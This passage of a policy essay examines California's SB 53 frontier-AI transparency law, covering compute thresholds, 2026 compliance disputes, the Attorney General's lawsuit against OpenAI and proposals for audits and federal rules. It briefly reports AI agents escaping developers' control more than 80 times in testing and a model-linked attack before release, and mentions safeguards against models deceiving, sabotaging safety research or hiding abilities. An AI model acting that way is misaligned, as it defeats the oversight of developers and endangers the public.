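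Critics of an earlier Californian bill had warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that keep pace with what models can do. The case for a compute threshold is that developers can calculate training compute before release and that the threshold spares small firms. But a fixed threshold becomes less selective as more models exceed it. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

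### GPT-4.1 and the undisclosed inputs

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4.1, because the company hasn't published the number of parameters or training tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need around 830 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations. That would be very large for a model OpenAI sold as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and nano are presumably smaller still. But price is weak evidence of size, and the total would be higher if OpenAI used heavy reinforcement learning or derived GPT-4.1 from a bigger model.

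If GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, today's rules would have required OpenAI to publish a full transparency report on 14 April, the day it released the model through its API. SB 53 has no exemption for a model that is weaker than another, so OpenAI could not have avoided the report by arguing that o3 was stronger. If GPT-4.1 was below the threshold, OpenAI would not have had to publish anything, however many people used the model. Making GPT-4.1 mini the default for free users a month later wouldn't have required a report either, since it was neither a new model nor a modified one.

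Transparency reports don't have to include training compute, and a developer whose model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to say so. When a developer publishes nothing, the public therefore can't tell whether it is exempt or violating the law. One sentence at launch stating whether the model exceeds the threshold would make this clear and reveal very little. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the Act's own threshold, and the Commission is supposed to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

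### Compliance in 2026

Large developers have published some safety information with most major releases since SB 53 took effect, but the law is not the only reason, because xAI and Google had already begun publishing more regularly in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI has adapted its documents the most. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq.

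The law requires only summaries at launch, so companies can publish the full reports later. Meta launched both Muse Spark and Muse Wonder with shorter texts and left the full reports for later. If both models are above the threshold, this is lawful as long as the shorter texts contained the required summaries. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to judge, because its card may have first appeared 13 days after the announcement. That would be a violation only if the model is above the threshold, outsiders were already using it for more than evaluation, and Google had published no equivalent document earlier. Public sources don't show whether any of these three conditions was met.

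The clearest allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high risk in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework commits the company to special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

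OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the model's safety report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without supervision. If OpenAI had always meant this, it did nothing wrong. But readers first saw this narrower interpretation in the report for the model whose compliance depended on it.

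The dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow their own rules, since vague rules are harder to break. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances, and ambiguous wording makes that defence easier. The allegation is still more serious than anything critics could bring against GPT-4.1, because the Midas Project could cite a statute that the Attorney General can enforce in court. In 2025, critics could only say that OpenAI had let people down.

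### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had set up its tests. The suit claims under older law that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

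The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. But Bonta did not need SB 53 to sue, and because it defines an incident so narrowly, he may have had good reason to rely on other laws. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology as calling both claims "novel, untested legal arguments". Courts have more often considered public nuisance claims in cases about guns and opioids.

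IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the complaint's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes the figure more credible than an opponent's own count. It also means the state learned far more by investigating than the public had from the six incidents OpenAI published in September.

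The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if each misleading statement counts as a violation. Bonta's more important demands are for court orders to change how OpenAI works and for the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct.

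OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also told the Associated Press that it had been open about the attack, with detailed technical and independent reports. But Bonta alleges that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of this, and both sides could be partly right, because OpenAI published a great deal about one incident and much less about the rest.

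### Trust and verification

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. After working on the report, one of its writers moved to Anthropic, another moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

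Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but events in 2026 support its argument. A watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, and Bonta's suit followed an attack that its victim had already made public.

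An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Lawmakers removed that requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) reports that they also dropped a provision letting the Attorney General write detailed rules. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, so the 10²⁶ threshold will stay the same until the legislature votes to change it.

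### Should the rules be stricter?

Industry critics thought even the final version of SB 53 went too far. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports OpenAI's warning that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 Californian environmental law that began as a simple requirement and came to be used for tying up building projects in long lawsuits. An analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 punishes missing paperwork rather than tangible harm. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would formalise what leading companies already did and that without it competition might push them to disclose less.

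So far Anthropic's prediction looks better. The companies kept releasing a flagship every couple of months in 2026, and summarising tests they were already running can't have added much work. The complaint about paperwork is stronger, because SB 53 sets no minimum quality for tests and a developer can comply by accurately describing poor ones. Critics on the other side use the same point to argue for a stricter law.

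The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes a middle position. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The history of these reports supports him. A 2023 law that specified what a system card must contain might have required tests that every model now passes, and probably would not have required developers to report whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

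TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed audits in Illinois because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements. Judging whether a biological risk is acceptable is highly subjective, but it is much less subjective to check whether a company ran the tests listed in its framework, used the version of the model it named and reported every result. An audit limited to those facts would catch selective reporting, which readers can't detect for themselves.

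In August, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI joined those calling for stricter requirements. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events such as break-ins, and to strengthen their cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). A large company can meet such requirements more easily than a new competitor, so the request also serves OpenAI's interests. But it does address a problem that the Hugging Face attack revealed, which is that a report published at deployment comes too late if a model does damage before its release.

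Newsom went further on 18 November, when, according to Rubio-Licht, he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, and a cap on AI systems improving themselves. The emergency shutdown resembles a provision of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. Critics called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. The second objection still holds, because a state order cannot shut down a copy of Llama 4 on someone's own computer.

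A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would apply the states' approach nationwide and suspend some state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). OpenAI favours a similar exchange, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as writing the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then barring the states from adding to them. The three states' laws contain milder provisions that let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

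A single national rule would spare companies from tracking three different deadlines for reporting incidents, and it would give readers in every state the same minimum disclosure. But if Congress copied SB 53 unchanged and barred states from going further, it would apply the 10²⁶ threshold nationwide and could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.
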